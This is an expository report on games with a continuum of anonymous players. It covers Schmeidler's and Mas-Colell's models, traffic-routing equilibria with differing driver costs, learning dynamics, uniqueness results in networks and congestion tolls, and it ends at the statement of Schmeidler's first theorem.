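# Games with a continuum of anonymous players: Schmeidler's model, Mas-Colell's model and idiosyncratic payoffs

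## Background: a population of players described by a measure

A nonatomic game models a strategic situation with so many participants that no single one affects the outcome. The usual examples are drivers choosing a road, voters in a national election and small buyers facing a few large firms. A driver's travel time depends on how many others take the same road, but one car more or less makes no difference. Game theorists represent such a population by a continuum of players, as numerous as the points of a line, and measure the size of groups instead of counting their members. Many of these games are also anonymous, meaning that a player's payoff depends on the player's own action and on the share of the population choosing each action, but not on who those people are.

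The continuum came into game theory from economics. Economists had long assumed perfect competition, under which no trader can influence the market, but their models had finitely many traders, each of whom does influence it a little. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, found this paradoxical and used a continuum of traders instead, crediting John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley with pioneering the idea. He compared this to fluid mechanics, where physicists treat a liquid as continuous although they know it consists of finitely many particles. He proved that in his market the core (the allocations that no group of traders can improve on by trading among themselves) coincides with the allocations that competitive prices produce, a result that is false for any finite number of traders.

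David Schmeidler was the first to study noncooperative games, in which players choose separately, with a continuum of players, according to *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2020). The problem grew out of his side job on a team advising on transport in Tel Aviv. It became part of his doctoral thesis in mathematics, which the Hebrew University in Jerusalem approved in 1969. John Nash had proved that, if players may randomise, every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games*, Schmeidler (1973) extended the theorem to a continuum of players and showed that, under a restriction on the payoffs, they need not randomise.

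### One player's share of the crowd

Suppose that n people on a campus each choose a canteen for lunch, and k of them choose canteen A, so A's share is k/n. Among the other n − 1 people, a diner in A counts k − 1 who chose A, while a diner elsewhere counts k. With n = 10 and k = 4, A's share is 0.4, but its share of the others is 3/9 ≈ 0.33 for a diner in A and 4/9 ≈ 0.44 for a diner elsewhere. With n = 10,000 and k = 4,000, these two figures are 0.39994 and 0.40004. In general, they differ from k/n by (n − k)/(n(n − 1)) and k/(n(n − 1)) respectively, and neither difference can exceed 1/n.

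In a game with finitely many players, each player faces a slightly different distribution of the others' actions. As the number of players grows, these distributions approach the distribution of all players' actions. In a continuum they coincide with it, so every player faces the same distribution. *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games* (Carmona and Podczeck, 2021) gives this as the reason why it is fairly easy to show that games with a continuum of players have equilibria.

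As each player's share of the population shrinks toward zero, players' incentives can also change. Milchtaich (2000), in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, enlarges a finite crowd by replacing each player with m copies, each carrying 1/m of the original weight. With two diners and two canteens, for example, the wait might be 5 + 20s minutes in the northern canteen and 10 + 20s in the southern one, where s is the canteen's share of the diners. If one diner goes to each, the southern diner waits 20 minutes and the northern one 15. The southern diner would rather have the other's place but has no reason to move, since two diners in the northern canteen would each wait 25 minutes. If each diner is replaced by 100 copies in the same canteen, a single copy who moves north waits 15.1 minutes instead of 20, so the even split is no longer an equilibrium. In the continuum,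 the mover waits exactly 15 minutes because one more diner does not change the wait there.

### Players, profiles and states

When there are infinitely many players, counting the members of a group doesn't give its share of the population, so the model uses a measure instead. A measure λ assigns a size to each group of players, and the size of two groups combined is the sum of their sizes if they have no members in common. The whole population I has size 1, so the size of a group is also its share of the population. The standard choice for I is the interval from 0 to 1, where each point is a player and the measure is length. Players between 0.2 and 0.5 then make up 30 percent of the population. A single player has length zero, and so does any finite group of players.

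An atom is a group of positive size that contains no smaller group of positive size. Typically it is a single participant with a weight of their own. Aumann gave General Motors as an example of a trader too big for the continuum, and he thought that many real markets need a mixed model, with a few large traders and a continuum of small ones. The pair (I, λ) is atomless, or nonatomic, if it contains no atoms. Every group of positive size can then be split into smaller groups of positive size, and individuals have no influence. Aumann remarked that the interval has no special significance and that a region of the plane would have worked as well.

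A strategy profile f gives each player i an action f(i). The profile must be measurable, meaning that the group of players choosing any given action must have a size. Aumann regarded groups without a size as pathological and of no economic interest, though Shapley later told Schmeidler that he saw a difficulty here for games. A measurable f determines the population state x, which lists the share of players choosing each action. In symbols, x = λ∘f⁻¹, so the share choosing action a is λ(f⁻¹(a)), where f⁻¹(a) is the set of players who choose a.

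Suppose there are three canteens, A, B and C. Players below 0.5 go to A, players from 0.5 up to 0.8 go to B, and the rest go to C. The lengths of the three groups are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the state is x = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If instead players above 0.5 go to A, those from 0.2 to 0.5 go to B and those below 0.2 go to C, the profile is different but the state is the same. Moving only player 0.37 from A to C in the first profile also changes the profile but not the state. A profile may also be mixed, giving each player a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. The share of an action is then the probability of choosing it, averaged over all players.

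### Payoffs and equilibrium

Player i's payoff function u_i(a, x) gives a number for each action a and each state x. Game theorists usually take it to be continuous in x, so that a small shift in the shares changes the payoff only slightly. Suppose the diners care only about waiting, and the waits in minutes are 4 + 12x_A in canteen A, 1 + 30x_B in B and 8 + 10x_C in C. At the state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), all three waits are ten minutes and nobody can gain by switching. At (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the waits are 11.2, 7 and 10 minutes, and the diners in A and C, who make up four fifths of the crowd, would each do better in B.

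A profile f with state x is a Nash equilibrium if, for almost every player i,

u_i(f(i), x) ≥ u_i(a, x) for every action a.

The same x appears on both sides because each player is negligible. With n players, the right-hand side would have to contain the state after i's move, which differs from x by 1/n in two entries. In an atomless population, one player's move leaves x unchanged, so each player compares actions against the same fixed list of shares. "Almost every" means every player outside some group of size zero. If player 0.37 chose badly, the state would stay the same, and so would everyone else's reasons for their choices.

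Treating one player's influence as zero rather than small can drastically change a game's equilibria. In an example from Carmona and Podczeck, each of n players chooses a number between 0 and 1, and everyone receives the average of all the numbers. A player who switches from 0 to 1 raises the average, and so their own payoff, by 1/n. Choosing 1 is therefore best whatever the others do, however large n is. In a continuum, no single player can change the average, so every profile is an equilibrium, including the one in which everybody chooses 0 and receives nothing. In the finite game, that profile is only an approximate equilibrium when n is large, because each player can still gain up to 1/n by deviating, and players who act on even tiny gains will all do so.

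### Why only the shares count

Because each player is negligible, each takes the state as fixed. Anonymity is the separate assumption, which only some games satisfy, that the state is all a player needs to know about the others.

The assumption is easiest to understand with finitely many players. Suppose that no player's payoff changes when other players exchange actions among themselves. Kara and Başar (2025), in *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, prove that this holds exactly when each payoff depends only on the player's own action and on how many of the others choose each action. Two lists of the others' actions have the same counts exactly when one is a rearrangement of the other, so a payoff unaffected by rearrangements depends on the others' actions only through the counts. With five players and three actions, a complete table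 of one player's payoffs has 3⁵ = 243 entries, and using counts reduces this to 45. All five players may have different payoff functions, and none of them is negligible, so a game can be anonymous without being large.

Anonymity also reduces what players have to know. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone correctly anticipates what the others will do, which is hard to believe of a city full of strangers. In an anonymous game, each player has to guess only the share of players choosing each action, and the correct guess is the same for all. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues think that facing the same choice regularly helps even more, because commuters who choose between a bridge and a tunnel every day can learn the shares from the traffic.

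*Nash Equilibria in Large Games* (Glycopantis 2014) uses a payoff that violates the assumption, which goes back to a remark in Schmeidler's 1973 paper, to show what the state leaves out. The players are the points of the unit interval, and each chooses −1 or +1. Player t's payoff from action a is |a − S_t|, where S_t is the size of the group choosing +1 minus the size of the group choosing −1, counting only players with numbers below t. If the lower half of the population chooses +1 and the upper half −1, then S_t is 1/2 for player 1/2, who earns 1/2 from the action +1. If the halves exchange actions, S_t is −1/2 and the same action earns 3/2. The shares are (1/2, 1/2) in both cases, so no function of a and x can give both payoffs. The game is therefore not anonymous, even though each player is negligible in the sense that no individual has any effect on S_t.

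The assumption can also fail in everyday cases. If a driver minds trucks more than cars, the driver's payoff depends on more than the share of traffic on a bridge. In *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*, Khan, Rath and colleagues give each player a trait, such as the tonnage of the vehicle, and let payoffs depend on the joint distribution of traits and actions. A driver can then care about how many trucks are on the bridge, but still not about which trucks they are.

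When someone can tell the small players apart, we have to show that they are negligible. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998), in *When are nonanonymous players negligible?*, study a single large player facing many small opponents who are not anonymous. As the number of opponents grows, the equilibria converge to those of the game with a continuum of small players if the small players' actions are observed with noise and the number of actions the large player controls stays bounded.

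### Where differences between players enter

In the simplest version, called a population game, all players share one payoff function u(a, x). *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) studies how players might learn to reach equilibrium in this setting. Because the payoff function is shared, equilibrium depends only on the state x, and requires every action with a positive share to earn the highest payoff available at x. The canteens with equal waits are an example. Since all the diners are alike, any profile with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is an equilibrium.

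In Schmeidler's model, each player i has their own payoff function u_i(a, x). Often the idiosyncratic part is a personal cost or taste added to a common payoff. Suppose that canteen B is up a hill, and that the climb is as bad as five more minutes of waiting for players from 0.6 upwards and no trouble for the rest. The earlier profile is no longer an equilibrium, because it sends players 0.6 to 0.8 to B, where the wait and the climb together are as bad as a fifteen-minute wait, when they could wait ten minutes elsewhere. The state (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) can still occur in equilibrium if players below 0.3 go to B, players from 0.3 to 0.8 go to A and the rest go to C. Every wait is again ten minutes, and only players who don't mind the climb go to B. When players' payoffs differ, an equilibrium therefore depends on which players choose each action, as well as on what share of them do.

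Players may also differ in how they respond to the crowd. In Milchtaich's games, everyone dislikes crowding, but to different degrees. A fixed personal cost cannot represent these differences, because one player may prefer action a to b when both are nearly empty and b to a when both are full, while another has the opposite preferences.

Mas-Colell (1984), in *On a theorem of Schmeidler*, dropped the list of players and described the game by a payoff distribution μ, which gives the proportion of the population with each payoff function. For the lunch crowd, μ puts weight 0.6 on the payoff function without the climb and 0.4 on the one with it. The idiosyncratic part is now the spread of μ, and if μ puts all its weight on one function, the game is a population game again. An equilibrium is a joint distribution of payoff functions and actions, which gives the proportion of players who have each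 payoff function and take each action.

The description by named players determines the description by a measure. Khan, Rath and colleagues (2017), in *On the equivalence of large individualized and distributionalized games*, write the game with named players as a measurable function G from players to payoff functions. The measure μ is then the distribution λ∘G⁻¹ that G induces, just as x is the distribution that a profile induces. Different functions G can induce the same μ. For example, moving the dislike of the hill from the players at 0.6 and above to those below 0.4 changes G but not μ.

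Authors disagree about which of these games to call "anonymous". Glycopantis, for example, reserves the word for Mas-Colell's version, in which players have no names, and calls Schmeidler's game "nonanonymous". Carmona and Podczeck apply it to any game in which the others' actions matter only through their distribution. Schmeidler, with Cerreia-Vioglio and Maccheroni, used "nonatomic anonymous games" in the title of a paper about the kind of game he had introduced in 1973. Khan and colleagues avoid the term and write "individualized" and "distributionalized" instead. This report uses "anonymous" in the wider sense, for games in which each player's payoff depends on the others only through the state x. Schmeidler's games therefore count as anonymous, even though their players have names and can have their own payoff functions.

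## Commuters choosing a road, with equal and with differing costs

A large population of commuters drives from the same suburb to the same city centre, and each driver chooses one of two roads. Road A takes 20 + 20x_A minutes and road B takes 10 + 40x_B minutes, where x_A and x_B are the shares of drivers on each road. Road B is quicker when empty but slows down more as traffic increases. If all drivers care only about travel time, they have the same payoff function, the negative of travel time in minutes, and the game is a population game.

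When both roads are in use at equilibrium, they take equally long, because otherwise drivers on the slower road would switch. Solving 20 + 20x_A = 10 + 40(1 − x_A) gives x_A = 1/2, and each road then takes 30 minutes. Neither road can be empty at equilibrium, because with everyone on A the drive takes 40 minutes while B would take 10, and with everyone on B it takes 50 minutes while A would take 20. In general, all routes in use at equilibrium take equally long and no unused route is faster, a condition transport researchers call Wardrop's principle.

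### The equilibrium as an inequality and as a fixed point

Let F(x) be the list of payoffs at state x, here (−20 − 20x_A, −10 − 40x_B). For any other state y, the sum ⟨F(x), y⟩ = F_A(x)y_A + F_B(x)y_B is the average payoff of a population with shares y if each road kept the travel time it has at x. A state x* is an equilibrium exactly when

⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for every state x.

Mathematicians call this a variational inequality. It means that no redistribution of the drivers would raise the average payoff at the current travel times. The inequality holds exactly when every driver is on a fastest road, because moving drivers from a slower road to a fastest one would raise the average. The travel times stay fixed in this test, even for large redistributions, because each driver decides alone.

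At (1/2, 1/2) both payoffs are −30, so the left-hand side is zero for every x. At (0.8, 0.2), road A takes 36 minutes, road B takes 18 and the average is 32.4. If these travel times stayed the same, moving everyone to B would cut the average to 18, an improvement of 14.4 minutes. Hadikhanloo and colleagues call the largest possible improvement at fixed travel times the gap. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive at every other state.

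Let BR(x) be the set of states in which all drivers use roads that are best against x. An equilibrium is also a fixed point of BR, meaning a state x* that belongs to BR(x*). When A has less than half the traffic, A is faster and BR(x) contains only (1, 0). When A has more than half, BR(x) contains only (0, 1). At an even split the roads tie, so BR(x) contains every state, including the even split, which is therefore the only equilibrium.

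Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that every population game with finitely many actions and continuous payoffs has such a state. The theorem applies to a map that assigns a set of points to each point of a closed, bounded and convex set, such as the set of all population states. It requires three properties, and BR has them all:

- BR(x) is never empty, because with finitely many actions at least one is best.
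- BR(x) is convex. If two states use only best actions, so does any mixture of them.
- The graph of BR is closed. If y_n is in BR(x_n) for every n, and the two sequences converge to y and x, then y is in BR(x), because payoffs are continuous.

The set of best responses must be convex at the tie. If BR(1/2, 1/2) contained only the two states in which everyone takes the same road, the map would jump from one to the other and have no fixed point. Hadikhanloo and colleagues also describe equilibria as fixed points of an ordinary function, which adds each action's payoff to its share of the population and then finds the population state nearest to the result.

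### Potential and monotone games

A population game is a potential game if its payoffs are the partial derivatives of a single function P of the state. For the two roads, that function is

P(x) = −(20x_A + 10x_A² + 10x_B + 20x_B²).

The potential's derivative with respect to x_A is −20 − 20x_A, the payoff on road A, and its derivative with respect to x_B is −10 − 40x_B, the payoff on road B. Substituting x_B = 1 − x_A into the potential gives −30(x_A² − x_A + 1), which is largest at x_A = 1/2. Every local maximum of a potential is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be a maximum. If people choose between two meeting places and each place's payoff is the share of people there, the potential is (x_A² + x_B²)/2. The even split is an equilibrium, although the potential is lowest there.

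The potential adds up the times drivers would need if they joined each road one after another and were slowed only by those already on it. In the actual game, the full traffic slows everyone, so the potential differs from minus the average travel time. That average is 60x_A² − 70x_A + 50 minutes, which is lowest when 7/12 of the drivers take A. The equilibrium therefore puts slightly too many drivers on B.

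A game is monotone if ⟨F(y) − F(x), y − x⟩ ≤ 0 for all states x and y, and strictly monotone if the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ. Hadikhanloo (2017), in *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games*, explains the condition as an aversion to crowds, meaning that players on average dislike actions that many others choose. If a share d of the drivers moves from B to A, the left-hand side is −20d² − 40d² = −60d², so the road game is strictly monotone.

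A strictly monotone game has only one equilibrium state. If x and y are both equilibria, the variational inequality gives ⟨F(x), y − x⟩ ≤ 0 and ⟨F(y), x − y⟩ ≤ 0. Adding the two gives ⟨F(y) − F(x), y − x⟩ ≥ 0, which strict monotonicity allows only if x = y. The meeting-place game has a potential but is not monotone, and it has three equilibria. Rock-paper-scissors between randomly matched members of a population is monotone, though not strictly, and has no potential.

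### Whether drivers learn the equilibrium

So far, nothing explains how half the drivers come to choose each road. Hadikhanloo and colleagues bring together and extend convergence results for several learning processes. In best-reply dynamics, drivers reconsider at a constant rate, and those who reconsider take the road that is currently faster. If the split starts at (0.8, 0.2), drivers leave A until it is even. In any potential game, the potential rises at a rate equal to the gap, so it keeps rising until the gap closes. In a monotone game with smooth payoffs, the gap itself shrinks at least exponentially. In both cases the population approaches the set of equilibria.

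In fictitious play, all drivers choose each morning the road that is best against the average of all past days. If everyone takes A on the first day, everyone takes B on the second, and the average is then an even split. If drivers break the tie in favour of A, they all take A on the third day, B on the fourth, and so on. The average converges to (1/2, 1/2), but the drivers spend 40 or 50 minutes on the road each day rather than the 30 minutes of the equilibrium. The general result for fictitious play also concerns only the average. It covers monotone games, as well as potential games that satisfy a technical condition.

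Under the replicator dynamics, which come from biology, a road's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. At (0.8, 0.2), A's share shrinks at rate 3.6 and B's grows at rate 14.4. These dynamics belong to a family called dual averaging, in which players respond to the total payoff each action would have earned so far, with some smoothing so that they do not all switch at once. In strictly monotone games, the state itself, and not just its average over time, converges to the equilibrium under standard kinds of smoothing. In rock-paper-scissors, which is not strictly monotone, the replicator dynamics circle around the equal mix forever and only the average converges. When play proceeds in daily rounds, the state still converges in strictly monotone games if the weight on the accumulated payoffs falls with the day n like 1/n^p, with p between 0 and 1.

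### When some drivers dislike road B

Now suppose that road B runs through a long tunnel, which some drivers dislike more than others. Each driver would accept up to c minutes of extra driving to avoid it, where c is uniformly distributed between 0 and 30 across drivers. A driver takes B if 10 + 40x_B + c is less than 20 + 20x_A, that is, if c is less than the travel time B saves.

This difference is the same for everyone, so it acts as a cutoff: drivers with a smaller dislike take B and those with a larger one take A. If the cutoff is k minutes, then x_B = k/30, and the difference between the travel times is 30 − 60x_B = 30 − 2k. In equilibrium the difference must equal the cutoff, so 30 − 2k = k and k = 10. One third of the drivers take B and travel for 23⅓ minutes, and the rest take A and travel for 33⅓. Since 30 − 2k falls as k rises, it equals k exactly once, so proving that an equilibrium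 exists doesn't require Kakutani's theorem.

When the drivers were identical, all of them were indifferent between the roads in equilibrium. When their dislikes differ, only drivers with a dislike of exactly ten minutes are indifferent, and that group has size zero. Everyone else strictly prefers one road, so the cutoff also determines which road each of them takes.

If every driver had the average dislike of 15 minutes, a quarter of them would take B, and the total cost would be 35 minutes on either road. More drivers take B when dislikes vary, because the share taking B depends on how many people have a dislike below the cutoff, which cannot be worked out from the average.

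The variation also stabilizes fictitious play. If the average share on B so far is m, a share 1 − 2m of drivers takes B the next day, or nobody does if m is above 1/2. If everyone again starts on A, the daily shares on B are 0, 1, 0 and 1/3, and then stay at 1/3. A small change in beliefs now changes the choices of only the drivers near the cutoff instead of the whole population.

Hadikhanloo's 2017 paper implies that this equilibrium is unique, except for the choices of a group of drivers of size zero. In the paper's model, players share one cost function but may have different sets of actions. The tunnel game takes this form if a driver with dislike c chooses between "A" and "B with c extra minutes". The equilibrium is unique because the cost function is monotone and, at any given state, almost every driver has a single best choice.

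A single cutoff is no longer enough when people choose among several destinations that they value differently, because each person's tastes are then a list of numbers, and such lists have no natural order. Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026) show in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* that the traffic on each route and one threshold for each destination are still enough to describe an equilibrium. The thresholds divide the possible tastes into regions, and everyone in a region chooses the same destination.

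### Crowding games with arbitrary differences

In the large crowding games that Milchtaich studies, drivers can differ both in how much they mind traffic and in factors that don't depend on traffic, such as a dislike of the tunnel. Player i's payoff from action j is g_ij(x_j), a continuous and strictly decreasing function of the share x_j of players choosing j. One player's functions need not be related to another's.

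Every such game has an equilibrium, and if the population is atomless, it has one in which nobody randomises. Milchtaich proves this with Kakutani's theorem, essentially as a special case of Schmeidler's results. A stronger result, specific to crowding games, is that the share of players choosing each action is the same in all equilibria, and so is each player's payoff.

To see why, suppose the drivers play one equilibrium on Monday and another on Tuesday, and some roads are busier on Monday. A driver who uses one of these roads on Monday would have found it better on Tuesday, and the driver's best choice on Tuesday was at least as good as that. So everyone who uses the busier roads on Monday is worse off on Monday than on Tuesday.

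Next, every driver who is worse off on Monday used one of the roads that are busier on Monday when driving on Tuesday. The other roads are no busier on Monday than on Tuesday, so a driver who used one of them on Tuesday could do at least as well on Monday by taking it again. The two steps together imply that everyone who uses the busier roads on Monday also used them on Tuesday, except possibly a group of size zero. The combined traffic on these roads therefore cannot be greater on Monday, which contradicts the assumption that each of them is busier. So no road is busier on Monday, and by the same argument none is busier on Tuesday.

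The drivers may differ in any way because the proof never compares one driver's payoff with another's. But it requires that everyone minds crowding at least a little. A group that did not mind it at all could switch between equally good roads and change everyone else's costs.

The share of drivers on each road is unique, but the equilibrium may not be. Suppose again that all drivers care only about time, and that 60 percent of them have red cars and 40 percent blue ones. Half of the drivers take B, but that half could consist entirely of drivers with red cars, or of all the drivers with blue cars and some with red ones. If avoiding the tunnel is worth even one second to the drivers with blue cars, they all take A, and everyone on B has a red car.

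Milchtaich proves that a large crowding game generically has only one equilibrium. Two equilibria count as the same if the same share of each type of player chooses each action, regardless of which players of that type do so. If there are finitely many types, the exceptions form a closed set of games that contains no nonempty open set, so an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can leave only one equilibrium. With infinitely many types, the set of games with a unique equilibrium still contains a countable intersection of dense open sets.

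The proof uses the average number of best actions per player in equilibrium. With identical red and blue cars, this number is 2 because everyone is indifferent. With the one-second dislike, it drops to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. A small change in payoffs can break ties and make the number drop suddenly, but cannot make it jump up. Every game with several equilibria has ties that an arbitrarily small change would break, so the number is discontinuous at such a game. A function that can drop suddenly but not jump up in this way is continuous at almost all games, in the topological sense just described.

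The result also limits how many types can be indifferent. With finitely many types, the number of best actions beyond one for each type, summed over all types, is generically less than the number of actions. So with two roads, at most one type is indifferent between them. Milchtaich applies this to animals looking for food, with species as the types and habitats as the actions. Generically, the number of species that feed equally well in more than one habitat is smaller than the number of habitats, so if there are many species, most are specialists.

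### Networks whose routes share roads

In a crowding game, drivers are slowed only by others on the same route. Real routes often share a bridge or a junction, so traffic on one route also slows drivers on others. The argument about Monday and Tuesday then no longer works, because a route's cost depends on more than the number of people who choose it.

*Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks* (Milchtaich, 2005) shows that if drivers' cost functions for each road differ only by a constant, such as a fixed dislike of a tunnel, then the traffic on every road and each driver's cost are the same in all equilibria, whatever the network looks like. When drivers differ in how much traffic bothers them, whether this holds can depend on the layout of the roads.

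In one of his examples, drivers can take road 1 or 2 to a town halfway and then road 3 or 4 to their destination, or they can avoid the town on a bypass. There are three classes of drivers, each with only one practical route through the town. The table gives their costs, multiplied by seven to get whole minutes, where x is the share of all drivers who use the road.

| Class | Share of drivers | To the town | From the town | Bypass |
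|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3/7 | road 2: 6 + 21x | road 3: 21x | 42x |
| II | 2/7 | road 2: 56x | road 4: 7x | 42x |
| III | 2/7 | road 1: 7x | road 3: 56x | 42x |

If class I takes the bypass and the others drive through the town, everyone's trip takes 18 minutes and nobody can gain by switching. If class I drives through the town and the others take the bypass, again nobody can gain by switching, but everyone's trip takes 24 minutes. Classes II and III are very sensitive to traffic on the roads they share with class I, so they stay out of the town when class I is there. Drivers in this game are indifferent between their two routes, but Milchtaich shows that slightly different numbers give two equilibria in which everyone strictly prefers their own route.

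Improving road 2 for one class can make all drivers worse off. If the constant 6 in class I's cost is raised, only the 18-minute equilibrium remains. If it is lowered but stays positive, the only equilibrium is the one with class I in the town, and everyone's cost is above 18 minutes. This generalises Braess's paradox, in which lowering the cost of a road raises the equilibrium costs of identical drivers.

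Milchtaich determines exactly which networks with a single origin and destination have unique equilibrium costs for every choice of strictly increasing cost functions. He calls the basic ones nearly parallel. Such a network has one route, two separate routes, or two separate routes with one or more parallel paths added between the same two points. Joining nearly parallel networks end to end also keeps the costs unique. Every other network contains one of four small "forbidden" networks. The example is one of these four, but without the bypass it is two parallel pairs of roads joined end to end, so its equilibrium costs are unique. In the networks with unique costs, the mix of driver types on each road is also generically the same in all equilibria.

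Meunier and Pradeau (2012), in *The uniqueness property for networks with several origin-destination pairs*, extend the question to drivers who make different journeys. On a ring road, each driver can go clockwise or anticlockwise. They prove that the traffic on every stretch is unique for all strictly increasing costs if and only if each stretch, in each direction, belongs to at most two of the possible routes. If three routes share a stretch in the same direction, some costs of the form a + bx lead to two different equilibria.

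### Tolls for drivers who value time differently

With identical drivers and no dislike of the tunnel, the average travel time is lowest when 7/12 of the drivers take A. At that split, A takes 31⅔ minutes, B takes 26⅔, and the average is about 29.6 instead of 30. The classical remedy, which economists discussed as early as 1920, is to charge each driver for the delay they cause others. This delay is the share of drivers on the road multiplied by the slope of its travel time, which is 11⅔ minutes on A and 16⅔ on B. Only the difference between these charges affects which road drivers choose, so a toll on B worth five minutes is enough.

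If drivers value time differently, the same toll is worth more minutes to some than to others. Charging each type a separate toll would solve this, but the toll collector would have to know every driver's type. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003) ask in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* whether one toll per road, the same for all drivers, is enough. In their model, a driver minimises travel time plus α times the toll, where α is the number of minutes the driver would give up to save one unit of money.

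With two roads, a cutoff in α again determines who takes which road. Suppose that α is uniform between 2.5 and 8.5 minutes per euro. If B has a toll of one euro, the drivers with α below 5, who value their time most, will pay it to save five minutes. They make up 5/12 of the population, which is the share that should be on B.

Cole and colleagues prove that suitable tolls exist for any network with one origin and one destination, provided that everyone cares about money at least a little. Their proof uses a rule that raises the toll on any road with more traffic than the target and lowers it on any road with less. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives a set of tolls that the rule leaves unchanged. Most of the proof shows that the traffic then meets the target, since tolls might also stop changing because they have reached zero or the maximum allowed. The proof doesn't show how to find the tolls,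 but linear programming can compute them if there are finitely many types of driver and travel times are convex functions of traffic.

*Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, 2004) and *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games* (Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian, 2004) extended the result to networks with many origins and destinations. The second paper replaced the fixed-point argument with a constructive one based on linear programming. Tolls can produce the traffic pattern with the lowest average travel time, and also any other pattern that minimises some function of the traffic on the roads, as long as more traffic on a road never lowers that function. In more general congestion games, though, the tolls may have to be exponentially large in the size of the game.

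Minimising travel time does not necessarily make drivers better off, because they also have to pay the toll. In the game with identical drivers, the five-minute toll raises everyone's total cost from 30 to 31⅔ minutes unless they get the money back. When values of time differ as above, drivers with α below 3⅓, about 14 percent of the population, gain even without a refund, and all others lose.

Cole and colleagues determine when the total cost, including tolls, is guaranteed to stay within a factor ρ of the travel time alone in every network. If drivers are the points of the unit interval in order of increasing α, and α is continuous, the condition is

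∫₀ᶻ α(a) da ≤ (ρ − 1) · α(z) · (1 − z) for all z between 0 and 1.

This requires α to grow without bound towards the upper end of the population, for example as (1 − a)⁻² does. No population with finitely many types meets this requirement, so for any such population there are networks in which efficient traffic requires extremely costly tolls.

Pricing is simpler when drivers all value time equally and differ only in personal costs that add to their travel time. Su and colleagues show that charging drivers for the delay they impose on others, and for scarce capacity where there are limits, then leads to the social optimum. In the game with the tunnel, when one third of the drivers take B, the delay imposed on others is 13⅓ minutes on both roads. The tolls are therefore equal and leave the equilibrium unchanged, which already minimises the total of travel time and dislike. Real travellers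 may differ in both respects, as in *Designing High-Occupancy Toll Lanes* (2024), where they vary in how they value time and in how much they dislike sharing a car.

All of these results treat traffic as a constant flow. Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026), in *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, consider it settled which constant flows tolls can produce, even when drivers value time differently, and study traffic that changes over the day, with tolls that may also change. If all drivers have the same destination and no road leads out of it, tolls can produce any possible flow, subject to a mathematical condition. They prove that this condition holds when drivers' costs are weighted travel times and the traffic lasts for a limited period. Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch (2025), in *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls*, study constant tolls in a model where queues form wherever traffic exceeds a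 road's capacity. Without tolls, all equilibria have the same costs and traffic eventually settles into a steady state, but with tolls neither is guaranteed.

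## Schmeidler's game: every player has a payoff function of their own

Drivers in a crowding game can differ in many ways, but all prefer emptier roads. Schmeidler's 1973 game drops this restriction. One player may avoid crowds, another may seek them out, and a third may care only about what a certain part of the population does. The equilibrium may no longer be unique, as in the earlier meeting-place game, which has three. But an equilibrium exists under two mild conditions, and if payoffs depend only on the population state, there is one in which nobody randomises.

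### The model

The players are the points of the unit interval, measured by length, and everyone has the same n actions. In a mixed profile f, player i takes action a with probability f_a(i), which must be a measurable function of i. Given a profile f, player i has a payoff vector

(u_i(1, f), …, u_i(n, f)),

whose entries are the payoffs from each of the n actions when everyone else plays as in f. A player who mixes gets the average of these entries, weighted by the player's own probabilities. The profile is an equilibrium if almost every player gives positive probability only to actions with the highest payoff in their vector.

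Payoffs here may depend on the whole profile, not only on the state x = ∫ f dλ, which lists the average probability of each action. The general model therefore includes games that are not anonymous. It also treats a mixed profile as a function from players to probabilities. *Nash equilibrium and the law of large numbers* (1998) starts from Pascoa's objection that this may not be the same as players randomising independently, because the law of large numbers can fail for a continuum of independent random variables. The problem doesn't arise in a pure equilibrium, because no player randomises.

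Schmeidler imposes two conditions on the payoffs:

- **Continuity.** For each player i and action a, the payoff u_i(a, f) is continuous in f under the weak topology. In this topology, profiles f¹, f², … converge to f if, in every measurable group of players, the average probability of each action converges to its average under f.
- **Measurability.** For every profile f and every two actions a and b, the players with u_i(a, f) > u_i(b, f) form a measurable group.

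Continuity makes each player negligible. If two profiles differ only in what one player does, every group has the same averages under both, so nobody's payoff can differ between them. *Lipschitz games* (2011) interprets the condition this way. Continuity also excludes jumps in payoffs. Suppose that drivers choose between roads A and B, and the police close A as soon as half of them use it. Everyone prefers A if fewer than half the drivers use it, and B otherwise. This game has no equilibrium, even a mixed one.

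Weak continuity also excludes payoffs that depend on how many players randomise. Suppose the interval is divided into 2k equal pieces, with players in the odd-numbered pieces taking A and those in the even-numbered pieces taking B. As k grows, the share of any group that takes A approaches one half, so these profiles converge weakly to the profile in which everyone takes A with probability 1/2. Such a payoff would jump in the limit, because everybody randomises there and nobody does in any of the profiles leading to it.

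The measurability condition ensures that players' best choices can form a profile. Suppose that the members of a group without a size always prefer A, and everyone else always prefers B. The only way to give all players their best action is a profile that is not measurable, so the game has no equilibrium. (Shapley's objection was to measurability itself, since it leaves payoffs undefined for most conceivable combinations of choices.)

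### Theorem 1: a mixed equilibrium exists

Schmeidler's Theorem 1 states that every game satisfying the two conditions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the result is a special case of the last theorem in Schmeidler's dissertation.

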